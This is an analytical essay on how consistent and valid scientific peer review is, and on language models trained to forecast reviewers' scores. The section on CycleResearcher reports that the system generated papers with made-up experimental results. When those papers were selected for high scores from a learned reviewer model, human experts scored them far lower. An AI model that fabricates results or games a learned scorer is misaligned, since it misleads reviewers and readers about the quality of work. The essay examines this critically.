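NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has run this experiment twice. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and gave each one to two independent committees. Their successors in 2021 did the same with more papers, and did not tell the committees that an experiment was under way. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, give these results:

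| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Both pairs of committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but in each year a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first one accepted. Rejections were more consistent, and in 2021 a paper rejected by one committee had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

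The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random picks would have produced an overlap of about one.

Many of the conflicting decisions were close calls. Area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviews, had marked some decisions as ones that could go either way. Counting those decisions as consistent lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the chairs about papers on which the committees had split. In 48% of the answers, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite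 verdicts.

Sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. Averaging handles these cases badly. If one reviewer in six notices the error and gives the paper a 2, while the others give it a 7, the average is 6.2. That is just above the acceptance threshold on the NeurIPS scale, so a model that predicts average scores would accept the paper. In a discussion, the reviewer who noticed the error could point it out to the others.

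The experiment may slightly overstate the disagreement, because authors received both sets of reviews and, for 50 papers, replied only to those for the copy with the higher average score.

No conference seems to have repeated the experiment since 2021. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) instead simulated second committees for 2017 to 2025, using public review scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. In the simulations, 20% to 25% of decisions changed, with no clear trend while submissions grew about 24-fold. Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment and found that it somewhat overstated how consistent committees were.

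### How reliable one reviewer is

An imitator learns from individual reviews, so what matters for it is the reliability of a single reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence split each score from 2014 into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With leniency removed, about half of the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share, which puts the reliability of one reviewer at 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence regard this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees. But each committee's figure was an average of at least three scores, and averages are more reliable than single scores:

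reliability of the average = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If one reviewer's scores had a reliability of 0.50, committees of three should have correlated at 0.75. Their actual correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of about 0.29. The 2021 correlation implies about 0.26, assuming four reviews per paper, which Huang found was typical that year.

Reviewers on the same committee may influence one another, which would explain the gap. Huang notes that ICLR reviewers see each other's opinions before they give their final scores, so their convergence counts as paper quality in a model of this kind. The comparison between committees avoids this problem, so the lower figures are probably more accurate.

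### Grant proposals

Grant reviewers have a harder task because the research hasn't happened yet. Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon ran the classic test in 1981. According to a critique by the psychologist Stevan Harnad, they took 25 funded and 25 unfunded proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and sent them to new reviewers. Reviewers agreed no more in physics than in the social sciences. Stephen Cole concluded that scientists at the research frontier lack consensus, so funders will inevitably reject many worthwhile proposals. Harnad complained that the published report left out crucial details, some of which he had to guess.

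*Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) compares two procedures that the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, applied to the same 140 proposals in 2024. In one, the applicants scored each other's proposals, and each proposal received about ten reviews. In the other, staff removed about half of the proposals and a panel of eight chose from the rest. The applicants' scores selected ten proposals and the panel selected eleven, with three in common. Random selection would have produced an overlap of about one.

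Because the two procedures differed in more than their reviewers, Butters and colleagues also resampled the applicants' reviews. On average, only 5.5 of the ten winners were selected again. Differences between proposals accounted for 8.9% of the variance in applicants' scores, and differences between reviewers accounted for 20.0%.

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) analyzed an experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 proposals for R01 grants, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each proposal got about 26 reviews. For overall impact, the score that matters most for funding, they estimate that the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2, and that it takes twelve reviewers to reach 0.5. Ratings of significance need at least 17 reviewers, while ratings of the investigator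 are the most reliable, perhaps because reviewers can count publications and past grants. Forscher and colleagues point out that this shortcut is reliable even if it isn't a valid way to judge investigators.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. The average intraclass correlations, which measure the share of variation in scores that comes from the applications, ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Each application had nearly five reviewers on average. If the correlations describe the reliability of the reviewers' average score, one reviewer's reliability would be roughly 0.18 to 0.28. Earlier studies cited in the paper found similar single-reviewer figures of 0.17 to 0.37 at the NSF, 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder that had tried to raise agreement.

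The next table puts these figures side by side, using the formula above to fill in whatever the studies don't give directly:

| | One reviewer | Average of three | Reviewers needed for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 3 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 3 |
| NSF | 0.17–0.37 | 0.38–0.64 | 2–5 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 0.26 | 0.51 | 3 |
| Norwegian funder, earlier study | 0.29 | 0.55 | 3 |
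| Volkswagen applicants | 0.09 | 0.23 | 11 |
| NIH proposals, Forscher and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.20 | 12 |

The NIH figure is probably too low for ordinary applications. All 48 proposals eventually won funding, half of them only after revision, so the sample lacked the weakest applications. Suppose merit and noise each have a variance of 1 across all proposals. The reliability is then 0.5. Among the best proposals, merit might have a variance of only 0.1, and the same reviewers with the same noise would then have a reliability of 0.09.

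Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that a mock NIH review may have found no reliability among reviewers because it included only top-quality proposals. In real scores from the NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences, they found that reliability estimates of zero are likely when the data include only the top proposals. Over the full range, the estimates were above 0.6. An estimate of zero among finalists is therefore compatible with reviewers who can tell good proposals from bad ones. But it does mean that they add little to the choice among finalists, which is often the choice a funder most needs help with.

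*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* appears to contradict these findings. It describes very high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who judged applications to a European Union fellowship scheme, and suggests that this may be partly due to the applications' high quality. But if nearly every proposal deserves a high score, reviewers can give similar scores without ranking the proposals in the same order, so such agreement is weak evidence of reliability.

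### What the disagreement consists of

More expertise does not seem to make reviewers agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that reviewers whom funders had picked for their subject knowledge would agree more than general panel members, but found that they agreed slightly less. Some reviewers strayed from the average more than others, but this accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* also finds that expertise made no difference to how often pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund.

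Some of the disagreement these studies count as noise is legitimate difference of opinion. One reviewer may care most about rigour and another about originality, and both may judge a proposal correctly by their own standard. If a rigorous but dull proposal gets an 8 from the first and a 4 from the second, the average of 6 is a compromise between their priorities, and it cancels no error because neither reviewer made one. A funder may want that compromise, but if it prefers one of the priorities, a model trained on the averages has learned the wrong standard.

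Even people who know a paper thoroughly disagree about its worth. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that when NeurIPS co-authors ranked their joint papers, they disagreed about a third of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers weight qualities such as rigour and significance differently when they give a single overall score. They propose that reviewers score each quality separately and that the organisers combine the scores by an agreed rule. Some experimental evidence supports this. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that Hal Arkes and Robyn Dawes, whose work on graduate admissions appears above, served on an NIH committee in 1995. They found that reviewers were more consistent when they rated several criteria separately than when they gave one overall rating, and NIH officials reacted to the finding with hostility. A developer could train a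 model on separate scores and let the funder choose the weights.

Reviewers could become more consistent without making better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers based on the number of references. The committees would agree perfectly, but their choices would be worthless. Like Armstrong, Cortes and Lawrence see some value in mistakes that vary.

Consistent verdicts from language models aren't necessarily good ones either. *APRES* (2026) describes a test, modelled on the NeurIPS experiments, in which committees of language models were more consistent than human committees. But a single model run at a temperature near zero would be even more consistent, even if its verdicts were poor.

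### Review scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the reviewers had been right as well as consistent by looking up how often the 2014 papers had been cited seven years on. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result. The correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers that they traced. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

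Selection would produce some of this contrast even if reviewers judged strong and weak papers equally well. Nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and this narrow range lowers the correlation, as it did for the graduate students in Dawes's study. Suppose the validity of the average score was 0.30 across all submissions and the conference accepted the top quarter by score. The correlation would then be about 0.22 among rejected papers, as observed, and 0.15 among accepted ones. Committees also considered things other than scores. A paper accepted despite low scores probably had some other strength, which further weakens the correlation among accepted papers.

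The observed 0.05 is still about two standard errors below 0.15. Selection therefore explains part of the difference, and there is weak evidence that the scores really are less informative for strong papers.

Combining accepted and rejected papers removes the problem of the narrow range, and the correlation then looks strong. But acceptance itself brings earlier publication and a large audience, both of which attract citations, so the combined figure partly measures the conference's influence rather than the reviewers' foresight.

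Grant studies face a worse version of the problem, because unfunded projects often leave nothing to measure. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* covers 227 successful applications out of 2,063. If a funder picked the top 11% by score, a validity of 0.20 among all applicants would shrink to about 0.09 among the winners. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* quotes a widely cited conclusion from a literature review that grant review is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". That conclusion may therefore be somewhat too harsh.

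The 2014 reviewers also answered two other questions, and both answers predicted the citations of accepted papers better than the main score did. Their judgments of whether a paper might have a major impact correlated with citations at 0.16, and their confidence in their own reviews at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence guess that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use and cite. The choice of which answer to train a model to imitate could therefore matter more than how much noise the model removes.

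### The most that perfect denoising could add

The reliability and validity of a single reviewer determine how much a model could gain by removing noise alone. Under Hogarth's formula, as the number of reviewers grows, the validity of their average approaches 1/√r times that of one reviewer, where r is one reviewer's reliability. For example, if one reviewer has a reliability of 0.3 and a validity of 0.2, the average of three reviewers has a validity of 0.27, and an average with no individual noise left has a validity of 0.37.

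The NeurIPS data allow the same calculation with measured reliability, though validity still has to be inferred. The committees' correlation of 0.55 gives a reliability of 0.29. For validity there are two possible starting points, the correlation with citations among rejected papers and the one among accepted papers. Each needs a correction for selection, which here assumes that the conference accepted the top quarter by score:

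| | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Perfect average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| NeurIPS, from rejected papers | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| NeurIPS, from accepted papers | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The two NeurIPS rows differ widely, but the proportional gain is the same in both because it depends only on reliability. Removing all the noise from a three-person committee's judgments would multiply their validity by about 1.35.

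Suppose a funder in the first example accepts the top quarter of its proposals. If it relies on three reviewers, the accepted projects will turn out 0.35 standard deviations better than the average proposal. With a perfect average of reviewers' scores, they will turn out 0.46 standard deviations better, and with perfect foresight, 1.27. So a model that removed all of the noise would noticeably improve the funder's choices, but it would close only about an eighth of the gap between three reviewers and perfect foresight.

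The rest of the gap comes from luck that nobody could have foreseen, merit that the outcome fails to record, such as that of a good paper few people cite because its field is small, and errors that reviewers share. Adding a second committee doesn't show how much each contributes, because its members share the first committee's errors as well as its knowledge. The experiments would have produced the same reliability if reviewers agreed only because they all favoured well-known laboratories.

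More noise does not always mean more room for improvement. At the reliability that Forscher and colleagues found for the NIH proposals, about 0.08, a perfect average would multiply one reviewer's validity by 3.6. Validity cannot exceed 1, so one reviewer's validity could be at most 0.28. If it were 0.05, the perfect average would reach only 0.18. Averaging such noisy reviewers can produce large gains only if the little they agree on is mostly correct.

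These ceilings apply to a model that reproduces the reviewers' pooled opinion. A model could exceed them if it didn't learn some of the reviewers' shared errors, or if it gave more weight to reviewers who know the subject. But most models will fall short of them, because they have to estimate the pooled opinion of a new proposal from reviews of other proposals.

Reliability also limits how closely a model can match individual reviewers' scores. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes this point about any outside system. With a reliability of 0.3, even a model that always gave the perfect average would correlate with each reviewer at only √0.3, or about 0.55. It would capture everything the reviewers agree on, but its validity in the first example would still be 0.37.

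## Models trained on the scores of reviewers and grant panels

Some conferences, including ICLR, publish their reviews, so developers can train models on many thousands of scores to predict reviewers' average opinion. Several of these models appear to match or beat individual reviewers, but a model can easily do well on the usual comparisons without judging papers well.

### How a model learns to forecast a score

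Developers usually start with a general-purpose language model and train it to reproduce people's reviews of papers, including the scores. Because reviewers disagree, the model learns how likely each score is. Suppose it gives a paper a 40% chance of a 3, a 35% chance of a 6 and a 25% chance of an 8. At a temperature near zero it would output 3, a clear rejection, but the average of its forecast is 5.3, close to the borderline. The average is the better guess if the aim is to minimize squared error.

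In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained CycleReviewer, a 123-billion-parameter model, on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and kept 782 papers for testing. CycleReviewer writes several reviews of each paper, in order from the harshest simulated reviewer to the most generous, and averages their scores.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer learns much less from reviewers. Jiang and Ng explain in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)* that a language model looks up related work and rates the paper on seven qualities, such as originality and clarity. A linear regression, fitted to the human scores of 150 ICLR 2025 submissions, then combines the seven ratings into one score. The reviewers' scores determine only the weight each rating gets, as in the older models of judges.

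### Why guessing the average beats a reviewer

To compare CycleReviewer with people, Weng and colleagues picked one reviewer of each test paper at random and measured how far that person's score was from the average of the other reviewers' scores. The mean squared error was 2.34 for the human reviewers and 1.43 for CycleReviewer, a reduction of 39%. (The paper's text claims 49%, which doesn't match its own table of results.)

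This comparison puts the human reviewer at a disadvantage. Suppose a paper has n reviewers and each has a reliability of r. As a share of the total variance in scores, the expected squared errors against the other reviewers' average are:

one reviewer: (1 − r) + (1 − r)/(n − 1)

the conference's average score, given to every paper: r + (1 − r)/(n − 1)

The second term, the noise in the other reviewers' average, is the same for both, so the constant guess beats a reviewer whenever r is below 0.5, even though it contains no information about any paper. Reviewers of research rarely reach 0.5. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) puts the reliability of one reviewer at 0.327 for ICLR 2025.

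If ICLR's reviewers were equally reliable in 2024, and each paper had three or four of them, the formulas give the calculated figures below:

| Forecast of the other reviewers' average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One reviewer (measured) | 2.34 |
| CycleReviewer (measured) | 1.43 |
| The conference average for every paper (calculated) | 1.4–1.5 |
| One reviewer, moved two-thirds of the way to the conference average (calculated) | 1.2–1.3 |
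| Perfect forecast of pooled opinion (calculated) | 0.6–0.8 |

By this measure, CycleReviewer does about as well as giving every paper the same score. The error of that constant score is sensitive to reliability, and at a reliability of 0.4 it would be about 1.8, clearly worse than CycleReviewer's. But a single reviewer's scores, if pulled towards the average, would still do slightly better than CycleReviewer's. This adjustment makes the scores less extreme without adding any knowledge of the papers, and a model trained to predict an average learns to make it anyway.

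CycleReviewer predicted 74% of the conference's decisions correctly, compared with 75% for individual reviewers, whose own scores had influenced those decisions. GPT-4o-mini, which Weng and colleagues used without further training, got 53% right, and its other results imply that it gave nearly every paper the same verdict. CycleReviewer did far better than a fixed answer would have, which shows that its predictions reflect differences between the papers, something the squared error alone could not have established.

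A reviewer can also have a large error for good reasons, such as being the only one to notice an incorrect proof. A model that misses the mistake will have a smaller error.

Squared error can also make an informative model look worse than a useless one. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini score 232 ICLR papers from their abstracts, using five procedures. All five had a higher squared error than always guessing the papers' average score, which would have given about 4.7. Yet when the model simply rated each paper from 1 to 10, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the reviewers' average. It ordered the papers moderately well, but its squared error was 8.4 because it scored them about two points too high. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

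### Correlations and verdicts

Correlations avoid the problem with the constant, because a constant can't rank papers. Jiang and Ng tested their system on 147 further ICLR papers and found a rank correlation of 0.42 between its scores and one human reviewer's, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. With so few papers, either figure could easily be off by 0.1.

They conclude that the system is approaching human-level performance. It is in the sense that it agrees with a reviewer about as well as a second reviewer does. But if two reviewers correlate at 0.41, a perfect forecast of pooled opinion would correlate with each of them at about 0.64. The system has therefore either kept the reviewers' noise or replaced it with errors of its own. Some of these errors may be random scatter that averaging repeated ratings would remove. In Huang and Zhou's tests, averaging five GPT-4o-mini ratings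 of each paper raised the correlation with reviewers from 0.40 to 0.48.

Other studies compare accept-or-reject decisions. The AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers and reviews them, has a reviewer that follows a conference's written guidelines. The reviewer was not trained on past scores, so it is not an imitator in the sense used here, but its developers' comparisons with people are among the best known. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that the reviewer matched 70% of decisions on 500 ICLR papers, compared with 73% for human reviewers. The human figure comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, which used different papers.

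A newer version combines five reviews and then makes a decision in the role of an area chair. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, report the results below for papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. The last row follows from the share of papers accepted:

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 73% | 66% | 0.49 |
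| Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 63% | 66% | 0.67 |
| Reject every 2025 paper | 56% | 50% | 0 |
| Accept every 2025 paper (calculated) | 44% | 50% | 0.61 |

The F1 score combines the share of accepted papers that a reviewer picks out with the share of the reviewer's picks that were accepted. A high score is easier to get when more of the papers were accepted. A reviewer who accepted every paper would get a higher F1 score than the human reviewers did, so the automated reviewer's higher score is not evidence of better judgment.

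Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so giving every paper the same answer always scores 50%. The automated reviewer ties with human reviewers on this measure, which is the most meaningful result in the table. But they make different mistakes. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers accepted 17%, so it would be a poor way to select papers for a conference with few places.

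Other studies also suggest that language models separate good papers from bad ones more easily than they make fine distinctions. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), all three models tested rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but they used less of the scale than people did. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compares papers from the top and bottom groups on measures such as citations and review scores, and treats the paper with fewer critical comments as the better one. The best combination was GPT-5.5 with the OpenAIReview system. Telling top papers from bottom ones is easier than choosing between two borderline papers, the choice committees most need help with.

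### What happens when a system aims for high scores

Weng and colleagues built CycleReviewer mainly to train a second model, CycleResearcher, to write papers that would score well. The papers contain made-up experimental results, because the project was about writing and planning. They also had a version of CycleResearcher write up to 100 candidate papers at a time and kept the ones that CycleReviewer scored highest. With 100 candidates, the average predicted score rose from 5.36 to 7.02. Published conference papers averaged 5.69 by the same measure.

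Three human experts then read papers that had gone through this selection and gave them an average score of 4.8. ICLR submissions averaged 5.5 that year, and accepted papers averaged 6.4. The experts may have been harsh in general, since they gave papers by *The AI Scientist* an average of 3.6, which is 0.7 points below the 4.3 that CycleReviewer had given a similar set. But they scored the selected papers about 2.2 points lower than CycleReviewer did.

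A forecast that is accurate for ordinary papers can be badly wrong for papers chosen because the forecast was high. This is the danger in Cunningham's proposal to search for whatever people would rate highest. A funder would face a milder version once applicants learned what its model scored highly.

### Screening grant proposals at "la Caixa"

The "la Caixa" Foundation uses its model for a narrower task. According to the abstract by Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, the algorithm looks for immature proposals before peer review and suggests their removal to a human overseer. Briefly's news summary, *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, reports that the foundation trained the model on successful applications from earlier years. In the 2025 round, the model flagged 122 of 714 applications as unlikely to succeed.

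As with conference papers, accuracy alone would be a poor measure of the model. If about 5% of applications win funding, a model that predicted failure for all of them would be right about 95% of the time. The useful figure is how many of the flagged applications would have won. A random selection of 122 would include about six future winners, so the screen has to do clearly better than that.

The foundation's two human checkers can catch obvious mistakes, but if they know the algorithm has flagged a proposal, they may look for reasons to agree. A stronger check would be to send flagged proposals through the full review without telling reviewers which ones were flagged. Even if all 122 were reviewed this way and none won, the foundation could only be confident that fewer than about 2.5% of such proposals would succeed. It would need several years of data to estimate the error rate well.

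Such a check would also measure only whether the model predicts the panel's choices, including the mistaken ones. Science|Business reported that the foundation's evaluators were sceptical of the screening, and noted that language models can't explain their decisions.

### AI reviews at conferences

Conferences have tried AI reviewing on a much larger scale but have mostly not had it assign scores. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar each. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. The system checked its own drafts for unsupported claims, and people inspected problems that a further automatic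 check flagged.

In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in spotting technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. In written comments, they most often complained that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Only 14% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. People chose whether to respond, so the results may not represent everyone involved.

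Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 papers into which a language model had inserted a flaw. The full system found 64% of the flaws, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. The full system found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of the flaws in significance. The test did not penalise false alarms, so it favours long reviews that list every possible fault.

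The system received no special training on reviewers' scores, so the pilot provides little evidence about imitation. It does suggest that current models help most with checking, which differs from judging whether research was worth doing.

Other conferences have been just as cautious. At ICLR 2025, organisers gave randomly chosen reviewers AI feedback on their draft reviews, and 27% of those who received it made changes, according to ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025). ICML, another machine-learning conference, offered authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before the 2026 deadline and hid the feedback from reviewers.

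### The missing test against later outcomes

All the comparisons so far measure agreement with reviewers or with their decisions. Testing whether a model judges research better than the reviewers it learned from requires checking both against later outcomes. No such test appears to have been published for a language model trained on review scores, although Dawes ran one for a much simpler model of an admissions committee.

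The closest studies used models that weren't trained on reviewers' or grant panels' scores, and their results conflict. Huang and Zhou looked up citations for 126 of the ICLR papers in their study. The reviewers' average score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with citations, and the best of the five AI procedures reached 0.38. That procedure scored papers in groups of five, and its scores still had a correlation of 0.30 with citations after Huang and Zhou controlled for the reviewers' scores. Its scores may therefore reflect something the reviewers missed, though Huang and Zhou present this only as an idea worth testing. The sample included unusually many very good and very bad papers, which raises correlations, and it left out papers with no citations.

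Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, found the opposite ranking. Reviewers' scores correlated with five-year citations at 0.14, and those of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, at 0.21. But the model dates from 2025, so its training text could have revealed which of these older papers had become famous. The model was also slightly better than reviewers at identifying papers in the top 1% by citations, but that comparison included the ordinary papers that reviewers had overrated and left out those they had correctly marked down, which makes the reviewers look worse than they were.

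In a proper test, researchers would train a model on past scores alone and have it score new submissions written after its training data ends. They would wait a few years, then compare how well the model's scores, a single reviewer's scores and the panel's average predicted the outcomes. They would also need to follow the rejected papers and analyse them separately, since acceptance itself brings citations. Running the same language model without the training on reviews would show how much of the trained model's judgment came from the reviewers.

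Such a test could not easily establish transcendence, because most conference reviewers score too few papers for researchers to identify the best reviewer. It could still show whether the model beats the panel. In the earlier NeurIPS calculation, a committee of three had a validity of 0.30 and a perfect average had 0.40. Researchers would need about 350 papers for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or about 1,900 if the model achieved only half of the gain.

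Much of what a test would need already exists. Weng and colleagues have released CycleReviewer, a model trained on reviews from ICLR 2024, and Huang and Zhou collected the reviewers' scores for 11,513 submissions to ICLR 2025. Researchers could now run the model on those submissions and compare its scores with the citations the papers have since received.

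## Evidence that scientists make the same mistakes

Having a second committee score the same proposals can reveal noise, but not errors that both committees share. A single project's outcome doesn't reveal much about shared error either, because a good project may fail through bad luck, but luck largely evens out over a large group of projects. If reviewers undervalue novel work, novel projects should on average turn out better than conventional projects with the same scores. Researchers can also find signs of shared error without knowing outcomes, by checking whether different kinds of reviewer give the same proposals different average scores.

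### How reviewers score novel proposals

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with an American medical school running a competition for research on endocrine disease. Each of 142 medical researchers scored the likely impact of 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, on a scale of 1 to 10. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

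Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers whose own publications were closest to a proposal's topic scored it about 1.1 points lower than reviewers whose publications were furthest from it. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the specialists did not just receive worse proposals. At least one group must share an error, although the scores alone can't show which. The researchers suspect that specialists notice more flaws.

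This difference could lead a model that imitates experts to rank proposals wrongly. If a funder sends proposals on crowded topics to specialists and those on obscure topics to outsiders, a model trained on the scores will learn to favour the proposals on obscure topics, whatever their merit.

A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. After controlling for the topic, the applicant's publication record and the proposal's presentation, they estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the least novel proposals, those with a little more novelty scored higher.

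Reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about conventional ones, so a noise audit would not have detected the penalty. Averaging scores would not have removed it either. By the estimate above, a proposal one standard deviation more novel than another loses about 0.77 points. A single score typically varies by 1.7 points, an average of five reviewers by about 0.76, and an average of fourteen by 0.45. With more than five reviewers, the penalty would therefore distort a comparison of the two proposals more than the noise in either proposal's average would.

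The size of the penalty is much less certain than these figures suggest. The estimate uses 689 scores, but they cover only about 50 proposals, and novelty differs only between proposals. When Boudreau and colleagues removed the control variables, the penalty shrank to 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20. An earlier version of the paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), estimated the penalty for one standard deviation of novelty at 4.5 percentile places in the ranking, whereas a loss of 0.77 points would lower a middling score by about 12.

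Boudreau and colleagues also could not assign novelty at random. They acknowledge that the novel proposals may have had worse prospects, in which case the lower scores were correct.

### What became of novel papers

Whether a penalty for novelty is a mistake depends on how novel work turns out. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 papers published in 2001, from every field, for 15 years. They looked for papers whose reference lists brought together two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs of dissimilar journals:

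novelty = sum over the new journal pairs of (1 − similarity of the two journals)

Two journals count as similar if papers tend to cite them alongside the same other journals. Eighty-nine percent of the papers cited no new pair of journals and scored zero. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it scored above zero but below the top 1%.

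One of their examples is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put a tissue-slicing instrument inside an electron microscope so that it could image brain tissue layer by layer. Both instruments already existed. The paper cited 19 journals, and nine of the 171 possible pairs of those journals were new. It did not reach the most-cited 1% of biology papers until 2012.

The table compares novel papers with similar papers that had no new pairs:

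| | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Citations over 15 years | 3% more | 16% more |
| Odds of being in the most-cited 1% | 13% higher | 57% higher |
| The same, counting only citations from the paper's own field | 11% lower | no clear difference |
| The same, counting only citations from other fields | 37% higher | 95% higher |
| Impact factor of the journal | 10% lower | 17% lower |

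The 57% increase is small in absolute terms, raising a 1% chance to about 1.6%. Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of being among the least-cited tenth, so reviewers are right to call such work risky.

Scientists were slow to recognize novel papers. In the first two years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and their advantage appeared only from the fourth year. For moderately novel papers, an advantage took at least nine years to appear. Highly novel papers in leading journals had the same delay, so publication in obscure journals does not fully explain it.

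The pattern fits an error shared within a field, where researchers undervalue a paper that outsiders find useful, but there are other explanations. Researchers in the field may have seen the merit of a new method at once and needed years to learn it. The journals may also have judged correctly by their own standards, because a journal's impact factor reflects citations in the two years after publication, when novel papers get few citations. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) links novelty to slower handling in about 700,000 publications, which could mean that reviewers resisted the papers or that editors had trouble finding reviewers.

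Two features of the study may also make novelty look better than it is. It covers only published papers, and if novel work has to be better to get published, the novel papers it includes will be unusually good. To exclude trivial pairings, Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years, which also excludes some new combinations that led nowhere. They did test other choices in an appendix.

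Training on outcomes instead of expert judgments would not necessarily avoid the problem. A model trained to predict citations after two years would learn to undervalue novel papers even if no reviewer had ever scored them.

### Manuscripts that leading journals rejected

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, tracked manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the journals accepted 62 of 1,008 manuscripts, and 757 of the rejected ones later appeared elsewhere. On average, accepted papers drew more citations than rejected ones, and papers rejected after review drew more than those rejected without it. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them without review.

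That last result suggests that the journals were not very good at spotting exceptional papers, but it doesn't suggest that they were worse than chance. They accepted only 62 of the 819 manuscripts that eventually appeared in print, so if their decisions had been unrelated to which papers reached the top 14, all 14 would have come from the rejected ones about one time in three. If accepted papers had been three times as likely as rejected ones to reach the top 14, that would have happened about one time in twenty.

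The study is also weak evidence of shared error. An editor can reject a manuscript without consulting anyone, so the rejections of the 12 papers that never reached reviewers may have been individual mistakes that a panel would have corrected. Some manuscripts may have suited a specialist journal better. EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016) concludes more broadly from the study that evaluation methods that raise average quality may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work.

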